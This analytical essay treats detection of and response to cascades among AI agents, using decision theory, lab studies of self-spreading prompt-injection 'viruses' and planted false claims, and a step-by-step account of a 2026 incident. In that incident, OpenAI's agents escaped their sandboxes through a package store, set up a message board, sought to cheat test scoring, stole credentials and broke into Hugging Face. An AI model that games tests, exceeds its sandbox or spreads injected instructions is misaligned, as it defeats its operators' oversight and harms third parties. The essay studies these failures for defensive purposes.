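A 1.6% chance may sound like a reason to do nothing, but that depends on the cost of doing something. Weather forecasters use a simple rule for this, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to Ångström in 1922. As Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain it, a precaution costs *C* whether or not the bad event comes, while doing without it costs the loss *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

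*p* > *C*/*L*

If a step costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent, the threshold is 1%, and a single report at 1.6% is enough to justify it. The same report falls far short if the step costs a tenth of the loss, because the threshold is then 10%. Suppose that each dangerous file among the 5,075 reports would do 100 units of damage. Spending one unit on every report would cost 5,075 units and prevent up to 8,000 units of damage. Spending ten units on every report would cost 50,750 units and still prevent at most 8,000.

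The same rule produces a ladder of responses. The costs below are again invented, with the loss set at 100.

| Response | Cost | Threshold | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the logs and a copy of the file | 0.05 | 0.05% | None, since the base rate is 0.1% |
| Wake an engineer to check | 1 | 1% | One report (1.6%) |
| Pause the agents that use the folder | 10 | 10% | Two independent reports (20%) |
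| Stop the whole system | 50 | 50% | Three independent reports (80%) |

The lower steps prevent nothing by themselves, because a check helps only if somebody then pauses the agents in time, and copies of the logs help only if somebody reads them. But the check can still be worthwhile. If it is always right, and the company pauses the agents only when it finds a danger, the average loss after one report is 1.16 units, including the check and the occasional pause. The average loss is 1.6 units if the company does nothing and 10 if it pauses at once. If a pause would prevent only half the loss from an incident, the probability of danger needed to justify pausing doubles to 20%.

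The loss in the formula, *L*, has to be an average that includes the rare, enormous incidents. When R is 0.99, the average cascade is fifty times the median, so a company that based *L* on its typical incident would set it far too low and wait for far too much evidence before acting.

The rule also assumes that people respond to the hundredth warning as they did to the first. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith model compliance as falling when warnings become less reliable. In one version, people act on about 40% of warnings if the forecaster issues them at a probability of 1%, and on 79% if the forecaster waits for 30%. For a precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss, the best threshold is then about 30% instead of 1%, and using it more than halves the expected cost. But when high probabilities are rare and people have very little patience, changing the threshold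 saves less than 5%, because people ignore nearly every warning either way. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the effect of false alarms on compliance is poorly understood. A company can avoid some of the problem by automating the lowest steps, such as copying logs, because software will keep responding however many false alarms there are.

### When any one observer can stop the system

If every observer has a stop button, false stops become more likely as the number of observers grows. If ten observers each independently have a 5% chance of a false alarm over a harmless file, the chance that at least one of them presses the button is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty observers, it is about 92%.

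*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why a group will act too often when each member can act alone, even if all of them want what is best for everyone. Each member makes random errors in judging whether the action would do good, and the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable estimate. In the paper's example, an action does one unit of harm and people's errors have a standard deviation of one unit. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action beneficial, and with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about one half.

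Extra buttons add little safety and cause many more false stops. Two observers with a button each would catch 96% of dangerous files but also stop the system for 10% of harmless ones. Ten would catch practically all the dangerous files but stop the system for 40% of harmless ones. If any two of the ten had to agree, false stops would fall to 9% and the company would still catch nearly all the dangerous files. But that works only if all ten look. If only two people see the file and both have to report it, the company would miss 36% of dangerous files. Requiring a fixed number of reports is therefore a poor rule for early signs that only a few people see.

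Vetoes cause the reverse problem, and Bostrom and colleagues use the same name for it. If a shutdown needs the agreement of ten managers, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will block a necessary shutdown about 40% of the time.

The proposed remedies include pooling the evidence, taking a vote and deferring to an institution with the authority to decide. People who can't communicate can each demand stronger evidence before acting. Someone about to press the button might ask what it would mean if everyone else had seen the same file and decided not to press it.

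The obvious objection is that many people who acted alone were right. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves and admit that history may not support their principle. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have held back useful initiatives in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes their admission. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects all agents, however they reason. Bostrom and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that sufficiently rational people could correct for it without talking to each other.

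Employees may well be under pressure not to speak up, in which case advice to conform would make things worse. The unilateralist's curse is a much better argument against giving each observer a stop button than against letting each one report, because reporting a file to someone who can combine the evidence helps to counter the curse. It seems sensible to let any one observer trigger steps that do little harm and are easy to undo, and to require combined evidence for other steps. The junior sailor's power to stop a carrier landing fits this rule, because a mistake usually just means that the pilot has to fly round and try again.

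### Waiting for confirmation

Combining evidence takes time. If an incident doubles in size every six hours and a company waits two days for confirmation, the incident will double eight times and become 256 times as large.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much damage has already been done. Call this *D*, and suppose that confirmation, when it comes, will be reliable. Waiting saves the cost of stopping, *C*, if the alarm was false, but adds 255*D* of damage if it was real. After one report, the odds of danger are 16 to 999, so stopping at once is the cheaper choice if

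*C* < (16/999) × 255*D* ≈ 4*D*

If confirmation took 12 hours instead, the incident would grow only fourfold and the limit would fall to about 0.05*D*. A company with a fast check can wait for confirmation in many cases where a company with a slower check should stop the system on a single report. Real incidents eventually run out of things to infect or break, so the figure for two days may be too high.

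Sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, is a formal method for deciding whether to act on the evidence so far or wait for more. The tester updates the odds that a problem is real after each observation, instead of fixing the number of observations in advance. If the odds rise above an upper limit, the tester stops and acts. If they fall below a lower limit, the tester drops the matter. In the simplest case, with two possible explanations and independent observations, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

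Suppose the company stops its agents when the probability reaches 50% and closes the case when it falls to 1 in 10,000. Technicians look at the file one at a time. The first finds it suspicious, which raises the probability to 1.6%. The second doesn't, and the probability falls to 0.3%. The next three do, and it rises to 5%, 46% and then 93%, so the company stops the agents after the fifth look. If the first two technicians had both found the file harmless, the company would have closed the case after the second look. If an incident is growing fast, the company should stop its agents at a probability lower than 50%.

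*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies similar reasoning to alarms about computer users, very few of whom are hackers. It derives how long it is best to wait before acting on an alarm. This optimal policy is hard to use in practice, so the paper also gives a simpler, short-sighted rule, which did better in simulations than common policies such as acting after a fixed number of alarms. Wald's test assumes that the file was either dangerous or harmless all along. A related method, quickest detection, is for systems that start out safe and go wrong at an unknown moment, which is often closer to what an operator faces.

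### Unknown rates, hostile reports and irreversible steps

All of this depends on the base rate, which operators usually don't know and which Axelsson also had to assume. If one odd file in 100 is dangerous, the chance of danger is 14% after one report and 98% after three. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the chances are 0.16% and 29%. A step that costs less than 0.16% of the loss is therefore worth taking after one report anywhere in that range. A pause that costs a tenth of the loss is justified after one report if the base rate is one in 100, but only after three if it is one in 10,000.

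The company could narrow the range by investigating a random sample of reported files and another of unreported ones. It needs the second sample because the cases people missed produced no reports to count.

The base rate matters less when a report contains something specific. Many harmless files look odd, but very few contain the administrator's password. If a detail appears in 80% of dangerous files and one harmless file in 1,000, a single accurate report of it raises the probability that the file is dangerous from 0.1% to 44%, more than two vague reports do. One observer who can show such a detail may deserve more attention than several who only have a bad feeling.

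People may also send reports for reasons of their own. If a disgruntled employee or a competitor raises false reports about another 5% of harmless files, the false-alarm rate doubles to 10%, and a single report implies only a 0.8% chance that the file is dangerous. One person with three accounts can make a 1.6% chance look like 80%. Once outsiders learn that three reports stop the system, they can stop it whenever they like. An attacker could also send false alarms until the staff no longer react. Axelsson cites advice from 1948, when security experts already knew that intruders did better during working hours because guards were used to false alarms then. The best defence is to check the evidence itself, since a malicious person can still be right about a file. An attacker can also try to look harmless, which lowers the share of dangers that observers notice and makes their silence less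 reassuring than in the example.

Finally, the cost-loss rule treats the cost of acting as known and complete once the company has acted. This is roughly true of a pause. But wiping a server, publishing an accusation or reporting a user to the police may do harm that continues after the company learns it was wrong, and wiping the server can also destroy the evidence of the mistake. *C* should include all of this later harm, so the threshold for such steps should be much higher. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is worse when nobody can reverse the action. But a leak of private records can't be reversed either, and delay can make one more likely. When acting and waiting could both do permanent harm, a short pause with a fixed time for review is often the better choice, unless the agents are running something, such as a hospital's drug orders, where the pause itself could do permanent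 harm.

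## Laboratory experiments on spread between AI agents

Experimenters can plant a false message and count the agents that go on to use it. This gives the transmission rates that the mathematical models do not specify, at least for the agents and tasks tested.

### One false claim in six teams

Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents using six popular software frameworks that let agents divide up a job and exchange results. Every team included a reviewer. The researchers wrote an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's standing instructions, then counted the agents whose output relied on the notice, leaving out any that mentioned it only to reject it.

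| Network shape | Framework | Final share of agents adopting the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, where work passes down a line | LangChain | 89.2% |
| Chain | MetaGPT | 100% |
| Star, where everyone works through a manager | CrewAI, LangGraph | 100% |
| Mesh, where everyone reads one conversation | AutoGen, CAMEL | 100% |

The shape of the network affected how fast the claim spread more than how many agents it finally reached. In the chains, the claim moved one agent at a time, while in the meshes nearly every agent had it within three messages. In the five frameworks with a 100% infection rate, the reviewers adopted the claim in every run, even though their job was to catch errors. In the star-shaped teams, a claim that started with the manager reached everyone, but the infection rate for one that started with a worker was only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

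These high figures depend on the false claim being in an agent's own instructions, where operators normally put things the agent should believe. In a separate test, the experimenters sent a false claim as an ordinary message, with 60 runs for each combination of framework and task type. The plain version hardly ever reached the finished work, except in one combination, where it did in 46.7% of runs. Disguised versions reached it in 77–100% of runs in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI. Rates near 100% therefore apply to errors that agents have some reason to trust, because of either an operator's mistake or an attacker's skill.

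Xie and colleagues also argue that teams become harder to correct as work proceeds. On average, a correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of affected work, and one at step 6 came after 3.9. But this measure counts only the work done before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if the agents accepted every correction immediately. It shows how much work there is to clean up, not how strongly agents resist correction.

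Their countermeasure is a filter that sits between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and sends the message back if any of them contradicts a claim it has already confirmed. In its strictest mode, it also checks every uncertain claim against outside evidence. The filter's three modes kept 89%, 93% and 94% of runs free of the false claim on average, although the strictest kept only 77% clean against one kind of attack in LangGraph. Asking each agent to check its own messages kept 32% of runs clean and used less than a quarter of the computation the strictest mode required. Two rival defences kept 79% and 76% of runs clean, but largely by halting the work, and only 11% and 16% of runs ended with a clean and usable result.

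Detecting the error without stopping it gave almost no protection. When the experimenters left the filter's checks running but removed its ability to block messages, 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

The filter may also have slowed the error without stopping it. In one star-shaped team, the strictest mode cut the estimated transmission rate from 0.42 to 0.04 and the final share of affected agents from 80% to 4%. But the estimated correction rate also fell, from 0.08 to zero, so by the growth condition the error was still spreading slowly. The true correction rate may not be zero, because it is hard to estimate when the error spreads so little. If it is zero, the filter would protect a system less well over weeks than it did in these short runs.

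### Errors that shrink along a chain

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers asked AI models about ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, and let errors arise naturally. A second model saw the question and the first model's answer, then wrote its own. In half of the 500 chains of models, a third model did the same with both earlier answers. The researchers defined a hallucination as a fluent statement that lacks factual support. They split all 1,250 answers into single claims, scored the claims using reference facts and an AI judge, and gave each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1.

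In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Both can fall together because later models improve an answer partly by cutting it. Of the claims tracked from one answer to the next, the later model corrected 35%, weakened 19% and deleted 11%. Another 4% had been right, but the later model made them wrong or needlessly removed them. Hallucinations that stayed unchanged made up 21%, and those that got worse made up 7%.

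Part of the improvement probably comes from the change of model rather than from one model checking another. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first and LLaMA-3-70B third, because each model's average score matches the average for that position to six decimal places. LLaMA may make fewer unsupported claims whatever its position. When the researchers varied the order, chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, while chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 still did better in last place than in first, where it averaged 0.418. On this rough comparison, reading earlier answers accounts for a little over half of the reported fall, and the change of model accounts for the rest.

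### Why the two results differ

Repeated discussion doesn't explain much here, although it gives a claim more chances to spread. The agents in the LangChain team passed their work down a line only once, as Jamshidi and colleagues' models did, and 89.2% of them still adopted the planted claim.

The kind of error explains more of the difference in results. A model that reads a false statement about DNA has been trained on many correct ones, but nothing in an agent's training could contradict a notice about where an invented project keeps its data. The notice also had the authority of an instruction. When Xie and colleagues sent a plain false claim as a message, most teams resisted it, which is much closer to what Jamshidi and colleagues found.

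The two scores also measure different things. One counts how many agents use a single claim, while the other averages over everything in an answer. The average can therefore improve in the same run in which a serious error passes down the whole chain. For example, an answer might start with eight false claims and still contain five of them at the end, including the wrong dose of a drug.

Wu and colleagues tested how much the apparent source of a plan matters. Across 20 scenarios and four model set-ups, agents did something harmful in 0–5% of normal tasks. When they inherited harmful work that seemed already under way, they continued it in 40–95% of scenarios. Direct requests for the same harm succeeded 5 to 45 percentage points less often. An agent that rarely starts something harmful may therefore readily join in when it seems to be under way. The other agents at the freight company did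 this when they found the password in the shared folder.

### Messages that spread themselves

Some messages lead each recipient to pass them on, so the instigator has to act only once. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces and households where each person had an AI assistant. The assistants could not contact one another, but their users exchanged documents. The researchers planted one infected document and counted an assistant as infected if it stored the document's message. They ran 36 settings with 3 to 12 assistants twice on each of four models. They also ran each model in three larger settings with 30 assistants and three infected documents.

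| Model | Assistants infected, small settings | Small-setting runs in which a chain reached four assistants | Early R, 30 assistants | Assistants infected, 30-assistant settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 1.3 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 2.1 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 1.6 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 1.6 | 90–100% |

Early R counts the infections caused by assistants that caught the message in the first 15 time steps. R later fell below one for every model as uninfected assistants ran out. The researchers call the early values indicative because each is based on only 19 to 30 early infections. One assistant that infected 19 others accounts for much of Kimi-K2.6's high early R, which would be about 1.4 without it.

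The spread was very uneven. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. At the average R of 1.66, a branching process this uneven dies out about 64% of the time when it starts from one infected assistant, compared with 33% if the number of infections each assistant causes follows a Poisson distribution. The outbreak grew in all twelve large runs, but each began with three infected documents, so they are a poor test of the 64% figure. The spread was more even with GPT-5.6 Luna, where no assistant infected more than three others.

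The well-connected assistants spread the message most. They were about as likely to catch it as other assistants with similar amounts of work (93% eventually did, against 92%), but many more assistants read what they wrote. An operator who can't check every document could therefore start with the most widely read ones.

Limited contact with infected documents slowed the growth in infections more than the assistants' resistance did. An assistant that read an infected document took up the message 69–100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18–55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. In the large settings, the number of infections grew by roughly one every two steps instead of doubling at regular intervals.

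Documents also kept spreading the message after the assistant that wrote them had moved on to other work. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps and led, through them, to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. In another run, one chain of infection stalled for 23 steps and then infected five more assistants. A quiet period is therefore weak evidence that such a cascade has ended, and clearing one assistant's memory does not remove the documents it wrote, which others can still read.

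*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured infection one generation at a time. In its chain experiment, an infected agent exchanged messages with a clean one. Both then lost everything except what they had saved in files, and the newly infected agents went on to meet others. It simulated a fixed number of meetings in each generation because following every infected agent would soon have become impossible. The infection rate dropped slightly in the second generation and then stayed roughly constant.

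The first carrier infected 61% of the agents it met. Among later carriers, 88% automatically saw the message again when their next session began, and they infected 55% of the agents they met. The other 12% of later carriers infected only 17%. Later carriers therefore infected about 50% on average, so R would exceed one if each carrier met more than two uninfected agents.

When agents passed an opinion along chains of up to ten generations, it often faded or turned into something milder, while the infection rate held up. An observer searching for the original wording could easily miss the later versions.

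Susceptibility varied widely between models, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro very resistant in these tests, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with tasks to do also spread the message less, mostly because they lost track of it while working.

### The AgentWorm measurements and projection

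In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) made 2,250 attempts to infect agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents. They counted an attempt as successful if the agent stored the message, acted on it and passed it on. Overall, 63% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Separately, the researchers ran 90 chains in which the message could pass from agent to agent for up to five steps. Average chain length ranged from 3.0 to 4.8 steps across different versions of the message, and chains were shortest on average for the version that agents reworded as they passed it on.

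The projection assumes a population of 40,000 agents that each meet five others per cycle. Multiplying five by the success rate gives 2.0 new infections per infected agent per cycle for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. At the higher rate, the infection would approach its maximum in seven or eight cycles. The paper elsewhere gives a figure of about five cycles, but starting from one infected agent and multiplying by 5.2 each cycle gives only about 3,800 after five. Even if operators cleaned half the infected agents every cycle, 37–58% of the population would be infected at any time, according to the projection.

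The figures of 2.0 and 4.2 are rates per cycle, so they are not comparable with the R of the document experiments, which counts all the infections an assistant causes during a run. The projection assumes five contacts and that everyone mixes equally. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, most infected assistants infected no one, and a shortage of contacts limited the spread. The projection also treats each contact as an independent chance of infection. Allowing up to three attempts on the model GLM-5 raised the success rate from 48% to only 56%, whereas three independent chances would have raised it to about 86%. One version of the message nearly always worked on GLM-5 and the other two failed more often than not, which is probably why repeated attempts added so little.

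### Agents as observers

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's instructions, stopped nearly all infection. The warning still worked when they tried to develop messages to get past it. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded its infected partner to delete the message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't need the warning. Even when the researchers made it the first carrier, it removed the message from its own files and alerted the other agent.

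The agents could message only one another, so these alerts were not escalation, and the experiment can't show whether an agent that notices trouble would tell a person. Wu and colleagues' test can't show this either, because it scores agents on the prohibited actions they carry out. An agent that quietly stops gets the same score as one that raises the alarm. An operator who relies on agents to report problems would have to give them a way to reach someone on duty, then plant both dangerous and harmless oddities to measure misses and false alarms.

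*Share-Borne AI Virus* includes a test of a simpler observer, a program that screens what assistants store in memory. The program flagged every infected memory, but also 4 of 24 harmless ones that looked like instructions. If one in 1,000 such memories were infected and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about 0.6% of alarms would be real. This problem would barely show up in the simulation, because about 90% of the memory entries its judge examined were infected.

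AI checkers can also miss errors. On human-labelled claims, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini judged 20.5% of unsupported claims to be supported. A much smaller model built to compare sentences made this mistake on 2.3% of them, although it was slightly less accurate overall. A monitor that looks only for harmful actions would also miss some agents that spread the message. In the tests with Kimi-K2.5, Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of agents passed the message on and 48% carried out its harmful instruction, so at least 7% spread it without carrying out the instruction.

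### From thirty agents to thousands

Comparisons within one experiment are the results most likely to hold elsewhere. If the same team stays clean far more often when a filter can block messages, the advantage of blocking probably doesn't depend on the exact number of agents. The values of R are less likely to hold elsewhere, because they depend on how often agents meet and when the run ends, both of which the experimenter chooses. In the 30-assistant runs, a step had no fixed length in hours, so an operator can't use these results to work out how much time they would have to respond.

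In both *Share-Borne AI Virus* settings, every assistant in a run used the same model, so a message that worked on one had a good chance of working on all the others. Real populations use a wider mix of models. At an R of 1.66, making about 40% of assistants immune would bring R down to one if contacts were random. Fewer would be enough if the immune assistants were the ones whose messages are most widely read.

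The messages were not typical either. The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find one that spread reliably among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. In the main tests, the message also had outside help that strict limits on the assistants' internet access would have blocked. An accidental error gets no such selection or help, and even deliberate attempts can fail. Papadopoulos and colleagues had little success making messages spread through a simulated social network. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, they found several attempts but none that spread very successfully.

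Small experiments are also bad at finding rare events. If all twelve of the large document runs had ended without an outbreak, the true chance of one could still have been as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent that behaves well in 20 normal tasks might do something harmful once in 50 tasks or once in a million. The experiments on inherited work show how agents respond to a seed event, but an operator can't use them to estimate how often one will occur.

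Deployed systems may be more exposed than simulated ones in some respects. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an isolation setting already available in OpenClaw stopped the infection completely, but almost none of the public configurations they examined used effective controls. Operators may also not know which of their agents can reach each other. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found possible hidden links between runs that were supposed to be separate. In one of them, mini-SWE-agent, they confirmed that two runs could exchange data under the default settings and that switching off the receiver's network access prevented this. They supplied the address themselves and used no AI model, so the test did not show whether an agent would find the path by itself.

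## The OpenAI and Hugging Face accident of 2026, step by step

In 2026, OpenAI's agents found hidden links of this kind by themselves. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have isolated it from the internet and from other agents. But agents often need to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from Artifactory, JFrog software that OpenAI ran internally to store them. Many supposedly separate agents used this service with the same password.

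OpenAI's technical report covers April to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and reasoning, mostly from 7–13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both accounts give times in UTC.

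### From a missing file to an outage

The earliest agent file that OpenAI has found in Artifactory dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on several Google Drive links, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying and attacked Artifactory in an attempt to reach the internet. It failed, but it accidentally left a file there.

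The agent that wrote the 12 May note was missing a protein database file and worked out that agents elsewhere might have it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own, which turned a software store into a message board. The password OpenAI had given them also let them write files, so they did not need to break in.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI, reports that the company began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June and that this model could also use the board. An unreleased research model that OpenAI trained while the board was open carried out most of the July attack.

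On 26 June, during a test called ExploitGym, agents used another flaw in Artifactory to make themselves administrators. The test has 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit known flaws in software. Over the next week, the agents ran their own programs inside Artifactory and shared passwords and results on the board. This activity overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' passwords and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. The rebuild erased the board.

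### The restart and the second board

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00. Roughly three hours later, agents used the rebuilt service to reach an outside website.

On the afternoon of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 found that it could still leave traces in Artifactory that others could see. Seven hours later it had concluded that its task was impossible, and at about 23:00 it posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on the new board, so the number had doubled about every half hour. Over the next three hours it rose only to 76, a doubling time of nearly six hours, perhaps because most of the agents likely to find the board early had already done so. The number grew again when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200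 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the agents were looking for a way to cheat. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. But they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They spent days trying to get around this check, but OpenAI's version did not include it, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

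The attack on Hugging Face came out of this effort. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's investigators, who believed that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Most agents had both motives, so the two explanations don't differ much, though nobody checked the classifications closely.

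### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 suggested asking the board for Hugging Face credentials, meaning passwords or the codes that programs use instead. The next morning another agent found and posted some that users had exposed on the internet. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked.

Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal credentials, which were on the board within half an hour. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. The agents went on to run code on 41 of the company's servers and download four private code repositories. Along the way, they took over someone else's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a staging post.

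At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. The attack then slowed, so luck may have limited the damage before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

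Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system that sorts the company's security signals linked several of them and flagged the intrusion. This probably happened on the Monday, about two days after the first disclosure of credentials. The company then used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. It had to run the model on its own machines because the commercial models it tried first refused to process material that looked like an attack. Its later changes included a system to alert staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

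Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

Meanwhile, agents had been attacking OpenAI's own systems since 9 July. On Sunday 19 July at 12:03, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about this activity, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and took full control of a machine outside their sandbox.

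On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service while investigating. OpenAI had the agents' files and Hugging Face had the record of the break-in, and neither could interpret its own evidence until it heard about the other's.

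### Who contributed what

An agent that needed a file started the 12 May exchange. In July, PHASEONE10841 started both the main board and the search for Hugging Face credentials. Neither agent was essential, though. Other agents had set up a smaller board on a different part of the same service about five hours before PHASEONE10841 set up its own, and PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it.

About ten hours after the main board opened, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. It took over PHASEONE10841's notes and became a coordinator, issuing about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from close to a fifth on 9 July to about a twentieth by 11 July. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that could be traced back to it. However, it was not one of the main coordinators of the Hugging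 Face attack.

The intermediaries were Artifactory, the leaked credentials, the application on Modal and the part of Hugging Face's systems that processed uploaded datasets. OpenAI, which had set the tasks, was the operator throughout because it could stop the runs at any time. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer also joined the board more often. The two effects are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task can use up all the time it has.

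Agents joined the attack much as people joined Granovetter's riot. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and participation then rose quickly to more than 90%. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But a proven method also made joining more useful, so the example of other agents may not have been the main cause.

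### How far the outside inquiry can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues had six days in OpenAI's offices, with access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and nearly all the messages on the main board. They estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to agents whose transcripts they had, so they are unlikely to have missed a large group of participants on that board.

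The investigators' account of why agents acted is less certain. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents involved. The model made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. At least 96 transcripts also contained false entries that the agents had created, although all the false entries the investigators found were small tests.

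OpenAI set the dates the investigators could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they point out. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its staff's response and the earlier events in training. Nearly all the public evidence about the warnings before July therefore comes from OpenAI or journalists.

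### The early signs

When OpenAI published its report, Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Some of the warnings reached people who could have stopped the runs, while others seem to have reached nobody.

| Date | Sign | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Too little monitoring of new models during tests | Two employees, who emailed executives | Executives put speed first and added no safeguards |
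| 13 May | Agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and probed its servers | Apparently nobody until an outside researcher found traces in September | Nothing at the time |
| About 26 May | Message board and forbidden internet access | An internal team at OpenAI | OpenAI reports no action, and the board stayed open |
| 27 June | Agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | A monitoring tool, then security staff | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
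| 5 July | Artifactory outage and evidence of a takeover | A monitoring tool, then security staff | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of an attack by unknown AI agents | The public, including OpenAI | OpenAI asked about its own data |

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends. That may be coincidence, but an operator whose agents run around the clock also needs people available on weekends who have the authority to stop them.

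### The employees' emails

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman broke the story of the emails in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, published in The New York Times in September 2026. The two employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the full story, which DT Next reprinted, executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. Employees also asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and said the company brushed their questions aside or acted too slowly.

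OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He added that it recognised that it needed to improve its security faster. The reporters saw the messages themselves, which are better evidence than later recollections. The claim that no safeguards followed comes from employees the newspaper did not name.

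The emails warned about how many dangers OpenAI would miss, not about a particular agent or run, so Bayes' rule for alerts doesn't directly apply to them. If they were right, tests that raised no alarms were weak evidence of safety, and executives had reason to find out what the monitoring covered. A small trial would have been enough to start with. For example, staff could have planted forbidden behaviour in a few runs and counted how often anybody noticed. The emails alone wouldn't have justified stopping every test, since employees at a large company probably raise many concerns that come to nothing.

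OpenAI now monitors its agents' written reasoning much more widely, and estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The estimate supports the two employees, although OpenAI expanded the system after the accident, when it knew what to look for. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, which they did not do on 27 June.

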